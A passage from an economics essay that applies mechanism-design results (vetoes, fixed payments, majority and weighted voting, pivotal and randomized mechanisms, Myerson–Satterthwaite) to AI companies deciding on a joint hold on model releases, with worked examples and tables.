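For three developers the density is (3 − s²)/8 when s is between 0 and 1, and (3 − s)²/16 when s is between 1 and 3. The first range contributes 0.156 to the average surplus and the second contributes 0.25, which makes 0.406. The same calculation for larger groups gives these figures:

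| Developers | Chance that the proposal passes with vetoes | Expected gain with vetoes | Expected gain from efficient decisions | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 75% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.188 | 0.406 | 46% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.125 | 0.467 | 27% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.078 | 0.520 | 15% |

If decisions were efficient, a group of any size would adopt the proposal half the time. With vetoes, each extra developer halves the chance of adoption. Two developers get most of the possible gain, but five get less than a sixth of it.

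Other payments would not help in this example. A developer that must pay δ accepts with probability (1 − δ)/2, and its valuation when it accepts averages (1 + δ)/2. Because the payments sum to zero, these averages still sum to n/2. The payments therefore affect only the chance that everyone accepts, which is the product of the (1 − δ)/2 terms. These terms also sum to n/2, and numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so every δ should be zero. By Kuzmics and Steg's theorem, no other strategy-proof, voluntary rule without a deficit can beat the table's figures.

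Payments become valuable when everyone knows in advance who will gain and who will lose. Suppose that only A and C are involved, and that A's gain and C's loss are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Without payments, C always refuses. If A pays C one half, the hold passes a quarter of the time, when A's gain is above one half and C's loss is below it. The expected gain is 0.125 out of a possible 0.167, which is again 75%. The remaining 25% is lost because, although the payment offsets the known difference between A and C, nobody can predict the exact gain and loss.

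Real developers' valuations are unlikely to be independent. An accident that made them all more worried, for example, would raise their valuations together, and they would agree more often than the table implies. If all valuations were always identical, a unanimous vote without payments would be efficient for a group of any size. The table shows how quickly the losses from vetoes can grow, but it is not a forecast of how often OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would disagree.

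### Why equal treatment means no payments

Athanasiou and Valletta show that the only *anonymous* veto rule with fixed payments is the plain unanimous vote, with every payment at zero. A rule is anonymous if it does not matter which participant holds which valuation. A rule with payments of 40, 15 and −55 is not anonymous, because if A and C exchanged valuations, so that A lost 50 and C gained 60, A would refuse to pay 40 and the hold would fail.

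The same rule follows from a mild requirement of balance between the two alternatives. If everyone values the proposal at the same amount, the decision should change when that amount changes from a gain to an equal loss. A unanimous vote meets this condition. Payments of 40, 15 and −55 violate it, because A would refuse the hold if each developer gained 10, and the hold would also fail if each lost 10.

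Kuzmics and Steg show that when participants' valuations have the same possible range, a rule that balances its budget and charges equal amounts to participants with equal valuations must split the cost equally. A joint hold has no construction cost, so each developer pays nothing.

A unanimous vote is the natural choice for a group that won't distinguish between its members. In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner find that it is the best rule among those whose decisions don't depend on members' identities, if nobody may end up worse off than under the default. Their main result uses a weaker condition and favours majority voting. But a unanimous vote gives C nothing, and the developers can compensate C only if they agree beforehand that C's position differs from A's and B's.

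Athanasiou and Valletta credit Knut Wicksell, and James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, with the argument that only unanimity ensures that collective action leaves everyone at least as well off. But when the parties can pay each other, consent does not by itself imply zero payments, because a gain can be divided in many ways that benefit everyone.

### Choosing the payments in advance

Athanasiou and Valletta do not say how a group should choose its payments, but they suggest that payments might recognise claims that outsiders can verify. For example, a partner who has lent money to a firm might ask for repayment before the partners dissolve it. C might point to penalties it would owe customers for late delivery under contracts it signed before the talks began. Such contracts would be better evidence than C's own forecast of lost sales, though they would probably cover only part of its loss.

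Whatever the basis, the payments must not depend on what the developers now say the hold is worth to them. Nor is it enough to settle the total. Suppose that C is to receive 55 million and that A and B have to share the bill. A's revenue is four times B's, while B has one and a half times as much computing power as A. An outside expert estimates, correctly, that the hold is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. The possible bases give these results, in millions of dollars:

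| Basis for sharing the bill | A pays | B pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 27.5 | 27.5 | B refuses |
| Revenue | 44 | 11 | the hold passes |
| Computing power | 22 | 33 | B refuses |
| Estimated benefit | 41.25 | 13.75 | the hold passes |

Equal shares are the easiest to explain, but they favour the developer with the most to gain and can drive away a developer with only a modest interest in the hold. Shares based on revenue track ability to pay, but they work here only because A happens to have both the larger revenue and the larger benefit. They would favour a well-funded developer with few sales, even one that gained a great deal from the hold.

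Charging developers based on their computing power favours those with few chips, and it could easily charge the wrong party, because the developer with the most chips may be the one that has a finished model and needs compensation. The group could instead base C's compensation on its computing power, on the theory that a hold leaves chips idle. That would favour the developers with the most chips, and it might pay C too much, because C could use its chips to serve older models or train new ones.

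Expected loss is the basis closest to the purpose of the payment, but it favours developers that can show a nearly finished model and a list of waiting customers. A newcomer might lose just as much but have less evidence of it. Whatever the basis, developers that know it in advance have a reason to change the facts it relies on, for instance by hurrying to finish a model to qualify.

The payments should allow for errors in the estimated valuations. Suppose an expert estimates the valuations of A, B and C at 60, 20 and −50, and each true figure is equally likely to lie anywhere within 10 of its estimate, independently of the others. With payments of 40, 15 and −55, A expects to gain 20, while B and C expect to gain 5 each. A always accepts, but B and C each refuse one time in four, so the hold passes 56% of the time. With payments of 50, 10 and −60, each developer expects to gain 10, which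 covers the largest possible error, so the hold always passes.

The equal split works here because the three valuations are equally uncertain. If the expert might be wrong by 25 about C but by only 2 about A and B, giving C most of the expected gain would be better. C could receive 75, with A paying 57.5 and B paying 17.5, and the hold would still always pass. This is the best way to get the hold adopted, but it rewards the developer that outsiders understand least, which would give C a reason to keep its accounts obscure.

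### Unanimity in the laboratory

Experiments also suggest that vetoes reduce efficiency. In *An Experimental Analysis of Unanimity in Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, Banks, Plott and Porter (1988) compared direct contributions of money with a type of auction as ways for groups to provide something that all members share. They tested each with and without a requirement of unanimous approval. The auction did better than direct contributions, and unanimity made both less efficient.

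In the unanimity version of the contribution experiment that Nicklisch and Fischer describe, subjects first chose how much to give, then saw the contributions and voted on whether to go ahead. A single no vote stopped the project.

Nicklisch and Fischer later compared unanimity with majority voting and a non-binding vote in *Ex Interim Voting*. Subjects again chose their contributions, then voted knowing what everyone had offered. If the vote failed, they got their money back minus a fee. Contributions were highest under unanimity, but the results for efficiency were mixed. The veto may have encouraged people to contribute more, since one dissatisfied member could stop the project.

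These experiments did not test fixed payments. Subjects chose their own contributions, so some who would have gained from the project could have voted no to protest against someone who gave too little. Fixed payments remove that grievance because nobody chooses how much to give. A developer might still refuse a deal that would benefit it because it thought the terms unfair. The theory rules this out by assuming that each developer cares only about its own valuation and its own money. If B resented gaining 5 while A gained 20, it might turn down the hold, and the developers would lose more good decisions than calculated above.

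## Is a majority vote without payments better than a veto with them?

With five developers whose valuations nobody can predict, vetoes eliminate more than five-sixths of the group's possible gain. A plain majority vote would recover most of that loss. Drexl and Kleiner find that, under certain conditions, no rule with payments does better than a majority vote, among strategy-proof rules that run no deficit and treat members alike.

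Drexl and Kleiner's participation condition is weaker than a veto. It requires that each member do at least as well by taking part as by staying away, where a member that stays away pays nothing but the others' decision still applies to it. Voluntary participation requires that each member do at least as well as under the default. Under a majority vote, A and B adopt the joint hold whether or not C takes part, and C loses 50 million either way. The vote therefore satisfies Drexl and Kleiner's condition but violates voluntary participation. The pivotal mechanism also satisfies their condition, even when it charges C 80 million for blocking a hold that would have cost C 85 million.

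### Why the group cannot get its money back

Refunds from the pivotal mechanism were zero in the joint hold. Drexl and Kleiner prove that they are zero under every rule that meets their conditions, whether or not its decisions are efficient. As with Groves payments, each developer's result includes an amount, h, that cannot depend on its own report. They show in two steps that h is always zero.

First, whatever the others report, the remaining developer can make a report that leaves nobody pivotal. Suppose A reports +60, C reports −50, and the rule would adopt the hold if B reported zero. If B reports +60, the hold still passes, and B is not pivotal because it would also have passed with B at zero. A is not pivotal because it sent the same report as B and the rule treats them alike, and C is not pivotal because it reported a loss and the hold passed anyway. If the rule would instead reject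 the hold with B at zero, B can copy the lowest report, and the same reasoning applies.

Second, when nobody is pivotal, the only payments are the h amounts. None of them can be negative, because a developer with a valuation of zero does not care about the decision and would stay away rather than pay a fee. A positive sum would create a deficit, so in this case all of them are zero. B's h does not depend on B's report, so it is also zero when B reports honestly. The same argument applies to A and C.

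Any money such a rule collects must therefore leave the group. The only rules of this kind that balance the budget are votes, in which each developer says yes or no, the proposal passes if enough say yes, and nobody pays.

### Why it costs too much to measure how strongly members feel

A vote ignores how much each developer gains or loses. A rule can take these amounts into account only by charging developers for influence, and the money they pay leaves the group.

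Take two developers, D and E, whose valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and let E lose 0.4 from a proposal. The rule sets a cutoff, c, for D. If D's valuation is above c, the proposal passes and D pays c. This happens with probability (1 − c)/2, and D's gain after paying then averages (1 − c)/2. The expected result for the two together is

(1 − c)²/4 − 0.2(1 − c).

At the efficient cutoff of 0.4, this comes to −0.03. With a cutoff of zero, D pays nothing and the proposal passes whenever D likes it, which gives +0.05. With a cutoff of 1, the proposal never passes, which gives zero. Both extremes beat the efficient cutoff, even before counting anything the rule might charge E.

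Drexl and Kleiner show that the extremes are best in this way whenever the distribution of valuations is *regular*. Let F(θ) be the probability that a valuation lies below θ, and f(θ) its density. The distribution is regular if f(θ)/(1 − F(θ)) does not fall as gains grow and f(θ)/F(θ) does not fall as losses grow. The condition on gains means that, among developers that gain at least a given amount, the proportion that gain only slightly more must not shrink as the amount rises. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions are regular. With every cutoff at an extreme, the decision depends only on who gains and who loses, which a vote reveals without payments.

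The condition fails when very large stakes are too common. If the ratios fall instead of rising, and valuations are independent, the pivotal mechanism is the best rule in the class. AI developers might be in that position if most holds would do them little harm but a few would make them lose their lead over rivals.

### What a majority achieves

For three developers with independent valuations between −1 and 1, the arithmetic is short. All three favour the proposal one time in eight, and they then gain 1.5 on average. Exactly two favour it three times in eight, and two average gains of 0.5 less one average loss of 0.5 leave 0.5. The expected gain from a simple majority is therefore

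1/8 × 1.5 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.375.

This is 92% of the 0.406 that efficient decisions would bring, and twice what unanimity achieves. The same calculation for other groups, with at least half the votes needed to pass, gives:

| Developers | Unanimity | Simple majority | Pivotal mechanism, after payments | Efficient decisions, if they were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
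| 3 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.219 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.467 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.469 | 0.269 | 0.520 |

Nicolaus Tideman and Gordon Tullock argued in 1976 that the pivotal mechanism's payments become negligible in large groups. In groups as small as these, the payments use up about half the gain.

In the joint hold, A and B outvote C, so the hold passes. The developers keep the surplus of 30 million, but C loses 50 million and receives nothing. The hold would still pass if C stood to lose 85 million, which would leave the group 5 million worse off. The vote would also reject a hold worth 60 million to A if B and C stood to lose 20 million and 10 million, even though the group would gain 30 million.

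A simple majority is not always the right one. If supporters gain G on average and opponents lose L, a proposal with k supporters among n developers is worth kG − (n − k)L on average. The required number of votes should be the smallest k for which this is not negative, which means rounding up

nL/(G + L).

With three developers and equal average gains and losses, the formula gives 1.5, so two yes votes should be enough. If supporters gain 20 on average and opponents lose 50, it gives 2.14, and approval should require all three. If the average gain is at least twice the average loss, one yes vote is enough. A mistaken estimate of G or L leads to worse decisions but gives nobody a reason to lie.

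New information could change the estimates. Drexl and Kleiner show that a vote remains best if only the number of members in favour is uncertain. If the strength of their preferences is uncertain, no single majority requirement suits every case, and in a large enough group the pivotal mechanism does better than a vote. These results assume that developers know their own valuations; voting among developers with different evidence about the same danger is a separate problem.

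Shao and Zhou (2016), in *Voting and optimal provision of a public good*, reach a related result for projects that cost money. A quota, meaning a required number of yes votes, is the best rule on average among strategy-proof rules that run no deficit and meet a condition they call kindness, which the pivotal mechanism can violate. Drexl and Kleiner describe these quota rules as splitting the cost equally. If two votes were enough to build the joint testing laboratory, A and B would approve it, and C would pay 15 million for something it values at 5 million.

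### Votes that coalitions cannot manipulate

Another argument for voting is that it resists collusion. In *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2016) require that no individual or group can gain by misreporting, whatever they believe about the others. For a single yes-or-no project, the only rules that meet this requirement are those that decide by the number of participants in favor.

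In one of their examples, ten people consider a project that costs 4 per person. Seven value it at 3 and three value it at 10, so the total value of 51 exceeds the cost of 40. No single person can change the decision, so the pivotal mechanism charges everyone 4, and the seven who value the project at 3 lose 1 each. If all seven report zero instead, the project fails and they pay nothing, and they need no contract to do this, just as A and B needed none when they colluded.

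Bierbrauer and Hellwig's general proof first shows that everyone must pay the same amount, which can depend only on whether the project goes ahead. Otherwise one member could lie to lower another's payment without losing anything itself, as B could for A under the pivotal mechanism. If a joint hold has a balanced budget, these equal payments must be zero.

Two versions of the joint hold illustrate the second part. The hold passes in the first, where A, B and C value it at 60, 20 and −50, and fails in the second, where they value it at 30, 10 and −70. The rule must also decide what happens when they report 60, 20 and −70. If the hold passes on those reports, A and B can get it in the second version by reporting 60 and 20. If it fails, C can block it in the first by reporting −70. To prevent both lies, the rule must give the same result in both versions, since each has two supporters and one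 opponent.

Bierbrauer and Hellwig assume that coalition members cannot pay one another, and think that allowing side payments would probably make even voting vulnerable. They expect the problem to fade in large groups, where each member would leave the bribing to others, but three companies are too few to rely on that. C would pay B up to 50 million to vote no, and A would pay up to 60 million for a yes. Since B already gains 20 million from the hold, A can match C's highest offer with 30 million. The hold then passes, but A's payment goes to B, which has the deciding vote, and C still loses 50 million. The bargaining would also give all three a reason to disguise their valuations again.

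### When everyone knows who will lose

Treating members alike makes sense if nobody can tell them apart beforehand. The proof that money cannot be returned also relies on this assumption, because B must be able to have the same valuation as A or C. But AI developers differ in revenue, computing power and how close they are to a release, and their rivals can see some of these differences.

Azrieli (2015) shows that the welfare lost through "one person, one vote" rises as stakes become more unequal. Weighting the votes can reduce this loss without payments. Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, find that the best weights match what each member can expect to gain from getting its way. If the stakes of A, B and C are usually about 60, 20 and 50 whichever side they take, their votes should carry those weights. A and B together then outweigh C, but A alone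 loses to B and C. The weights would have to be based on outside evidence, for the same reason that fixed payments do.

Even weighted votes give no new information when everyone already knows which side each developer is on. Suppose A and B each gain between 0 and 1 from a hold, and C loses between 0 and 2, with all amounts in each range equally likely. A and B always vote yes and C always votes no, so any voting rule without payments either adopts every hold or rejects every hold. The expected total gain is zero either way. If A and B each pay C one third for a hold and all three have a veto, the expected total gain is 0.148, so in this case a veto with payments is clearly better than a majority vote without them.

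The developers could also combine fixed payments with a majority vote. If A and B each pay C one half, and two yes votes are enough, the expected gain rises to 0.25, compared with 0.292 from efficient decisions. The payments offset the differences that everyone can see, and the majority vote prevents one developer's unexpectedly large loss or small gain from blocking the proposal. Each developer can still safely vote honestly, because a fixed payment only changes how much approval is worth to it, and does so before it votes. Drexl and Kleiner's theorem does not show that this combination is the best available, because the combination treats the developers differently.

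The earlier example with an outside expert shows the same effect. With payments of 40, 15 and −55 and a veto for each developer, the hold passed 56% of the time. If two votes were enough, it would pass 94% of the time, failing only when B and C both refused. An outvoted developer would lose at most 5 million.

The majority must not also set the payments. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2024) analyses an agenda-setter who proposes both the level of a public good and everyone's contribution, and needs only some members' votes. With that power, A could propose a hold and have C pay B for it, which would give B a strong reason to agree.

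### Can a developer be outvoted?

All these figures assume that C obeys a vote it has lost. In Drexl and Kleiner's model, members that don't take part are still subject to the decision, as residents of a town are when it passes a new law. But a company that has made no binding promise can release its AI model anyway. It might even do better than under the default, because it would be selling while A and B held back. Unless C can be bound, its ability to leave amounts to a veto, and the best strategy-proof rule is again a veto rule with fixed payments.

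Developers could give up that veto in advance by signing a binding contract before they know which side of a particular decision they will be on. In the three-developer example with valuations between −1 and 1, each expects to gain 0.125 from a majority vote and only 0.063 from unanimity, so all three would choose the majority vote. However, a developer that already knows its valuation is −0.8 would expect to lose 0.2 by joining, because the other two would outvote it one time in four. C, with its finished model, would refuse to sign unless the contract also covered enough later decisions in which it expected to gain.

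If a statute made the majority's decision binding on every developer, C's signature would not be needed, and C could no longer keep the right to release by refusing to sign. Grüner's *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy* shows that when members compare a new rule with majority voting and equal cost shares, instead of with a veto, efficient rules may exist that leave nobody worse off in expectation. C could still lose heavily from a particular hold, because this result concerns only expected outcomes. Fixed compensation would limit that loss and make both a contract and a statute easier for C to accept.

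## What is gained by relaxing honesty, certainty or secrecy?

The best strategy-proof rule sets the payments in advance when every developer has a veto, and a majority vote does well when none has. Both conclusions require that honesty be each developer's best choice whatever its rivals report, that the reports alone settle the decision, and that neither the rivals nor the organisers know what the hold is worth to anyone. Economists have dropped these requirements one at a time to see how many more good decisions a group makes.

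### Leaving out one developer at random

One way to balance the pivotal mechanism's budget, as Nath and Sandholm's example showed, is to ignore one developer and give it whatever the others pay. The computer scientist Boi Faltings had already suggested, in *A Budget-balanced, Incentive-compatible Scheme for Social Choice* (2004), that a lottery could choose whom to ignore. In the joint hold, the three possible draws have these results, in millions of dollars:

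| Left out | Others' valuations sum to | Decision | Payment | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | default | C pays A 20 | +20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| B | +10 | hold | A pays B 50 | +10 | +70 | −50 | +30 |
| C | +80 | hold | none | +60 | +20 | −50 | +30 |
| Average | | | | +30 | +30 | −40 | +20 |

If the lottery leaves out A, C's loss outweighs B's gain, so C is pivotal and pays A the 20 that B would have gained. If the lottery leaves out B, A changes the decision from no to yes and pays B the 50 that C loses as a result.

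A developer loses nothing by reporting honestly, even if it already knows the result of the draw. If the draw excludes it, its report affects neither the decision nor the money it receives. Otherwise, it faces the ordinary pivotal mechanism, under which no other report can leave it better off than an honest one.

The developers keep 20 million of the surplus on average, compared with nothing under the pivotal mechanism for all three. In an example from the patent *Social choice determination systems and methods*, four tenants choose features for a renovation worth at most 4 units to them. They lose all 4 to the pivotal mechanism's charges, but keep 3 on average if one tenant is left out at random.

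Keeping the money inside the group also means that no outside collector can gain by distorting the decision. *Budget Balance in Social Choice* (Faltings, 2006) illustrates this with an airport where four airlines value a take-off slot at 10, 8, 3 and 1. If the airport auctions two slots, the winners pay 3 each and the airport collects 6. If it closes a runway and sells one slot, it collects 8. An agency that kept the pivotal mechanism's charges might likewise prefer proposals that divided the developers sharply.

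The lottery does not help C, which loses in all three draws and in one of them pays 20 million to keep the default. Faltings describes the rule as individually rational, but the proof in the patent compares a participant's result with what it would get by staying out while still being bound by the decision. That comparison leaves out the option of insisting on the default, which C would choose if it could.

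B's possible windfall of 50 million is easier to remove. In *Budget-Balanced and Nearly Efficient Randomized Mechanisms*, Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues analyse a variant in which each developer pays or receives its average amount across the three draws. A always pays 10 million, C always pays about 7 million and B always receives about 17 million, so the lottery decides only whether the hold goes ahead. The developers must then report before the draw, because a developer that knew the draw had excluded it could still lower its payment by lying.

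When valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the developer that the lottery ignores gains nothing on average, so the group's expected gain equals what a group with one fewer member would gain from efficient decisions. This is 0.333 for three developers, 0.406 for four and 0.467 for five, compared with 0.375, 0.375 and 0.469 under a simple majority. The lottery therefore beats the vote when there are four developers. Drexl and Kleiner's argument for voting does not rule this out, because it applies only to rules under which every set of reports leads to a definite yes or no.

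In the worst case, however, a balanced rule without randomness can cost the group almost 100 million if no developer can gain or lose more than that, by Nath and Sandholm's bound. This happens when the ignored developer has the most at stake and the others are almost evenly divided. Leaving out one of three developers at random lowers the worst average loss to about 67 million, and in larger groups the reduction is closer to half. For example, if A and B each gained 50 million from a hold and C lost 70 million, the hold would pass only when the lottery left out C, and the group would keep 10 of its 30 million on average.

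Leaving out only a developer whose report could not change the decision anyway can give developers a reason to lie, because each developer's report helps to determine whether another's matters. Nath and Sandholm give a case in which a participant lies to improve its own chance of being left out. Their calculations for two participants suggest that a different randomized rule could have a much smaller worst-case loss, but they did not find that rule.

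Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues prove a more encouraging guarantee for Faltings' rule. With n participants, it preserves at least (n − 1)/n of the best possible total value if no participant places a negative value on any alternative. For a public project with a known cost, they raise this share to n/(n + 1) by sometimes building the project regardless of what participants report.

The joint hold meets their condition if C's loss of 50 million counts as a value of 50 million for the default. The hold is then worth 80 million in total and the default 50 million. The guarantee secures two-thirds of 80 million, or about 53 million, which is only about 3 million of the developers' 30 million surplus once the default's 50 million is subtracted. The group could also lose money under the guarantee. If A gained 50 million while B and C each lost 45 million, leaving out B or C would lead to a hold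 that cost the group 40 million.

### Honesty that is best only on average

A weaker standard than strategy-proofness requires only that honesty be each participant's best choice on average when the others are honest. In 1979 Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, showed that under this standard a group can always make the efficient decision and still balance its budget. Nath and Sandholm note that the rule requires the probability of each valuation as an input, and that the participants must all know these probabilities.

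The rule, known as the *expected-externality mechanism*, pays each developer what its report is worth to the others on average. Take two developers, D and E, whose valuations d and e are equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1. If D reports d, the proposal passes when e is above −d. E's average gain from this is

∫ e/2 de, from −d to 1, which is (1 − d²)/4.

D receives this amount from E. By the same reasoning, E receives (1 − e²)/4 from D. On balance, D therefore receives

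(e² − d²)/4,

and E pays it. The budget balances in every case, and the developer with the more extreme valuation pays the other.

To see why honesty is best, suppose that D reports r instead of d. The proposal then passes with probability (1 + r)/2. Leaving aside the payment to E, which D cannot influence, D's average result is

d(1 + r)/2 + (1 − r²)/4.

This is largest when the report r equals d. A higher report makes the proposal more likely to pass, but the payment falls just enough to deter exaggeration.

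The protection disappears if D learns something about E. Suppose d is 0.5 and D discovers that e is −0.4. An honest report leaves D with 0.478, but D could report 0.41, still secure the proposal and end up with 0.498. AI developers watch one another's hiring, chip purchases and product announcements, so each would often know more about a rival than the rule was designed for.

The rule also fails if developers can refuse to take part. A developer with valuation θ can expect a result of

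θ²/4 + θ/2 + 1/12,

which is negative for every θ below about −0.18. Some 41% of developers therefore expect to lose. One that would lose 0.5 from the proposal expects to end up 0.10 behind, and it would veto the whole procedure.

A gift of 1/6 to each developer would be enough to bring in even a developer that stood to lose 1. Together the two gifts cost 1/3, the entire average surplus. The funder's promise, which made honesty safe in every case, would also cost 1/3 on average for two developers, so the funder saves nothing here by settling for honesty that is safe only on average.

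### What a veto still costs

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no payment rule solves this problem. They studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an object. If the possible values overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not, no rule can ensure every worthwhile trade while also making honesty each side's best choice on average, letting either side refuse, and using no outside money. In the joint hold, A is the buyer and C is the seller, and the object is C's restraint.

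The weaker standard helps somewhat, because payments can depend on what the developers report. Suppose A's gain and C's loss are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A states the most it will pay, and C states the least it will accept. If A's figure is at least as high as C's, the hold passes and A pays C the amount halfway between the two figures.

A and C both have a reason to misstate their figures. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found a stable pattern in which A offers two-thirds of its gain plus 1/12, and C asks for two-thirds of its loss plus 1/4. The hold then passes whenever A's gain exceeds C's loss by at least 1/4.

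If A gains 0.9 and C loses 0.6, A offers 0.683, C asks for 0.65, and the hold passes. C would have refused the best fixed payment, which is 0.5. But if A gains 0.6 and C loses 0.4, A offers 0.483, C asks for 0.517, and the hold fails, though it would have passed with the fixed payment. The expected gain is 0.141 out of a possible 0.167, or 84%, compared with 75% for the fixed payment.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rule does better in this case as long as both sides can refuse. But other patterns are also stable. If A expects C to ask for an impossible sum, A has no reason to make a serious offer, and the same is true of C.

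Their method also works for larger groups. Valuations again lie between −1 and 1. Because a developer with valuation θ can pretend to a lower one, a rule can collect at most 2θ − 1 from it on average when the proposal passes. These amounts must sum to at least zero on average, or the payments would need outside money. So the valuations of n developers must sum to at least n/2 on average when the proposal passes.

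The best rule therefore adopts only proposals whose valuations sum to more than a cutoff. For two developers the cutoff is 1/2, and for three it is 1. Three valuations sum to more than 1 one time in six, and the sum then averages 1.5, so the expected gain is 0.25. The figures for other groups are:

| Developers | Veto, honesty always best | Veto, honesty best on average | Efficient decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
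| 2 | 0.250 | 0.281 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.203 | 0.467 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.157 | 0.520 |

The veto in the middle column is weaker than the one to its left. A developer that knows its own valuation can refuse if it expects to lose, but one that agrees may still lose in a particular case.

Five developers double their expected gain by accepting the weaker standards, but still achieve only 30% of what efficient decisions would bring. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when every member of a group can refuse a project whose cost grows with the group, the chance of carrying it out falls towards zero as the group gets larger, even if the project is almost certainly worthwhile. Each member has so little influence on the decision that it can understate its benefit, and so pay less, at almost no risk to the project.

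Giving up the veto helps more than giving up strict honesty. With a plain majority vote, three developers gain 0.375, which is 50% more than the 0.25 in the table, and they don't need to agree on any probabilities.

### An outsider who knows the total

The funder's promise gave each developer the whole surplus of 30 million, at a cost to the funder of 60 million. Suppose each developer must also pay a fee, f, if the hold passes, and nothing if it fails. For honest reporting to remain each developer's best choice, the group must adopt the hold only when the reports sum to at least f. Each developer then gains S − f if the hold passes and zero if it fails.

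Nobody can lose under this rule. The only danger is a deficit, which arises if the developers' combined results exceed the surplus. Avoiding a deficit requires n(S − f) ≤ S, so S can be at most nf/(n − 1). For three developers and a fee of 24, the rule is efficient and needs no outside money when the surplus is between 24 and 36.

This is the basis of a result by Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*. If a trustworthy outsider can place the surplus within such limits, the developers can have efficiency, strategy-proofness, a veto for each of them and no deficit. If the outsider knows that the surplus is exactly 30, a fee of 20 also balances the budget:

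| Developer | Surplus known to be 24 to 36: payment | Result | Surplus known to be 30: payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pays 54 | +6 | pays 50 | +10 |
| B | pays 14 | +6 | pays 10 | +10 |
| C | receives 56 | +6 | receives 60 | +10 |
| Left over | 12 | | 0 | |

With exact knowledge, the three developers reach the equal split that they could not safely reach by reporting their valuations and dividing the total. The payments are the same, but the outsider now sets the size of each share, so C cannot change its own payment by exaggerating its loss.

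Nakamura also proves that no rule can extend these limits. Any rule that met all the conditions for the range from 24 to 36, and also for some case outside it, would have to charge the same fee of 24 throughout. With a surplus of 20, each developer would then lose 4. With a surplus of 45, the developers would gain 63 in total, which is 18 more than the hold creates. In the corresponding theorem, a balanced budget requires the exact surplus, but the theorem assumes at least three alternatives, so it does not settle whether a yes-or-no hold could balance its budget without it.

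Larger groups need more precise estimates, because with n developers the lower limit must be at least (n − 1)/n of the upper limit. An estimate can be off in either direction by up to a third for two developers, 20% for three and 11% for five.

A wrong estimate never harms a developer or gives one a reason to lie. If the outsider sets the limits at 24 and 36 but the true surplus is 20, the hold fails and the group forgoes that surplus. If the true surplus is 45, the hold passes and someone must cover a shortfall of 18 million. The developers cannot avoid this shortfall by agreeing to cancel the hold whenever the reports sum to more than 36, because that rule would reward lying. If A valued the hold at 75, the surplus would be 45 and an honest report would cancel the hold, so A would report 60 instead and gain 21.

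An outsider that fears a deficit has a reason to set the limits, and therefore the fee, too high. A higher fee leaves the developers with less and makes them more likely to lose a worthwhile hold.

Nakamura gives the example of a mediator using land records and crop yields to estimate what two farmers would gain by settling a boundary dispute. The surplus from a joint hold looks harder to estimate, because it is a small difference between large numbers. If an expert could be wrong by 10% about each developer, errors of up to 6, 2 and 5 would leave far too wide a range for the surplus, from 17 to 43.

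Yet the same estimates are precise enough to set fixed payments of 50, 10 and −60, which all three developers would always accept. Knowing the surplus is more useful when outsiders know the total better than its parts. That might happen if a hold mainly moved customers from C to A and B, since those gains and losses would cancel in the total.

### Developers who know one another's valuations

In other cases the developers may be well informed while the court or regulator enforcing their agreement is not. The economist Hal Varian proposed the *compensation mechanism* for such situations in 1994. He wrote about a firm that chooses how much harm to cause its neighbour, but a yes-or-no version is simpler.

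Suppose that only A and C are involved, and both know that A would gain 60 and C would lose 50 if C held back. A names the amount C will receive for holding back, and C names the amount A will pay. Each owes a small fine if the two amounts differ. C then decides whether to hold back.

C has no reason to overcharge A, because C receives the amount that A named. C does best by matching A's figure and avoiding the fine. A figure below 50 is unstable, because C would not hold back and A would do better by naming more. A figure above 60 is also unstable, because A would name less so that C kept the default. The only stable outcomes are equal figures between 50 and 60, and C holds back in all of them.

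The enforcer doesn't need to know either valuation, but the budget balances only if the figures match. The two developers must also settle how to share the gain of 10, since any matching figure in the range is stable. If A wrongly believes that C would lose only 40 and names 45, C does not hold back and the deal fails.

James Andreoni and Varian tested a related scheme in 1999, using a prisoner's dilemma in which each player could first make a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. Suppose that holding back costs D 20 and benefits E by 30, while it costs E 15 and benefits D by 25. Without payments, neither holds back. If E offers D a little more than 20 to hold back and D offers E a little more than 15, holding back becomes best for both, and each ends up about 10 ahead.

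In theory the offers should always produce cooperation. Andreoni and Varian found encouraging support for the scheme, but their subjects did not always cooperate. Subjects' feelings about cooperation and fairness also influenced how they responded to the offers.

The *quadratic transfers mechanism* also assumes that participants know one another's valuations, but it balances the budget whatever they do. Participants buy votes for or against each alternative. The price of a participant's votes on an alternative is their number squared, multiplied by a constant, c, so each further vote costs more than the last. An alternative with more votes is more likely to win but never certain to. If the hold has H votes and the default has N, the hold passes with probability

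e^H/(e^H + e^N).

The mechanism divides each participant's payment equally among the others. Since nobody gets any of their own payment back, the refunds do not change how anyone votes.

*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) shows that a stable outcome exists if c is at least half the largest valuation. For the joint hold, this means c must be at least 30. With c at 30, A buys about 0.25 votes for the hold and B about 0.08, while C buys about 0.21 against it. Each also buys the same number of opposite votes on the default. The hold then passes 56% of the time. After the payments, A expects to gain 32 million and B 14 million, while C expects to lose 29 million. The total expected gain is about 17 million, less than the 20 million from Faltings' lottery and the 30 million from a majority vote.

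Monroe and Waggoner prove that with a suitable c, the mechanism achieves at least a share

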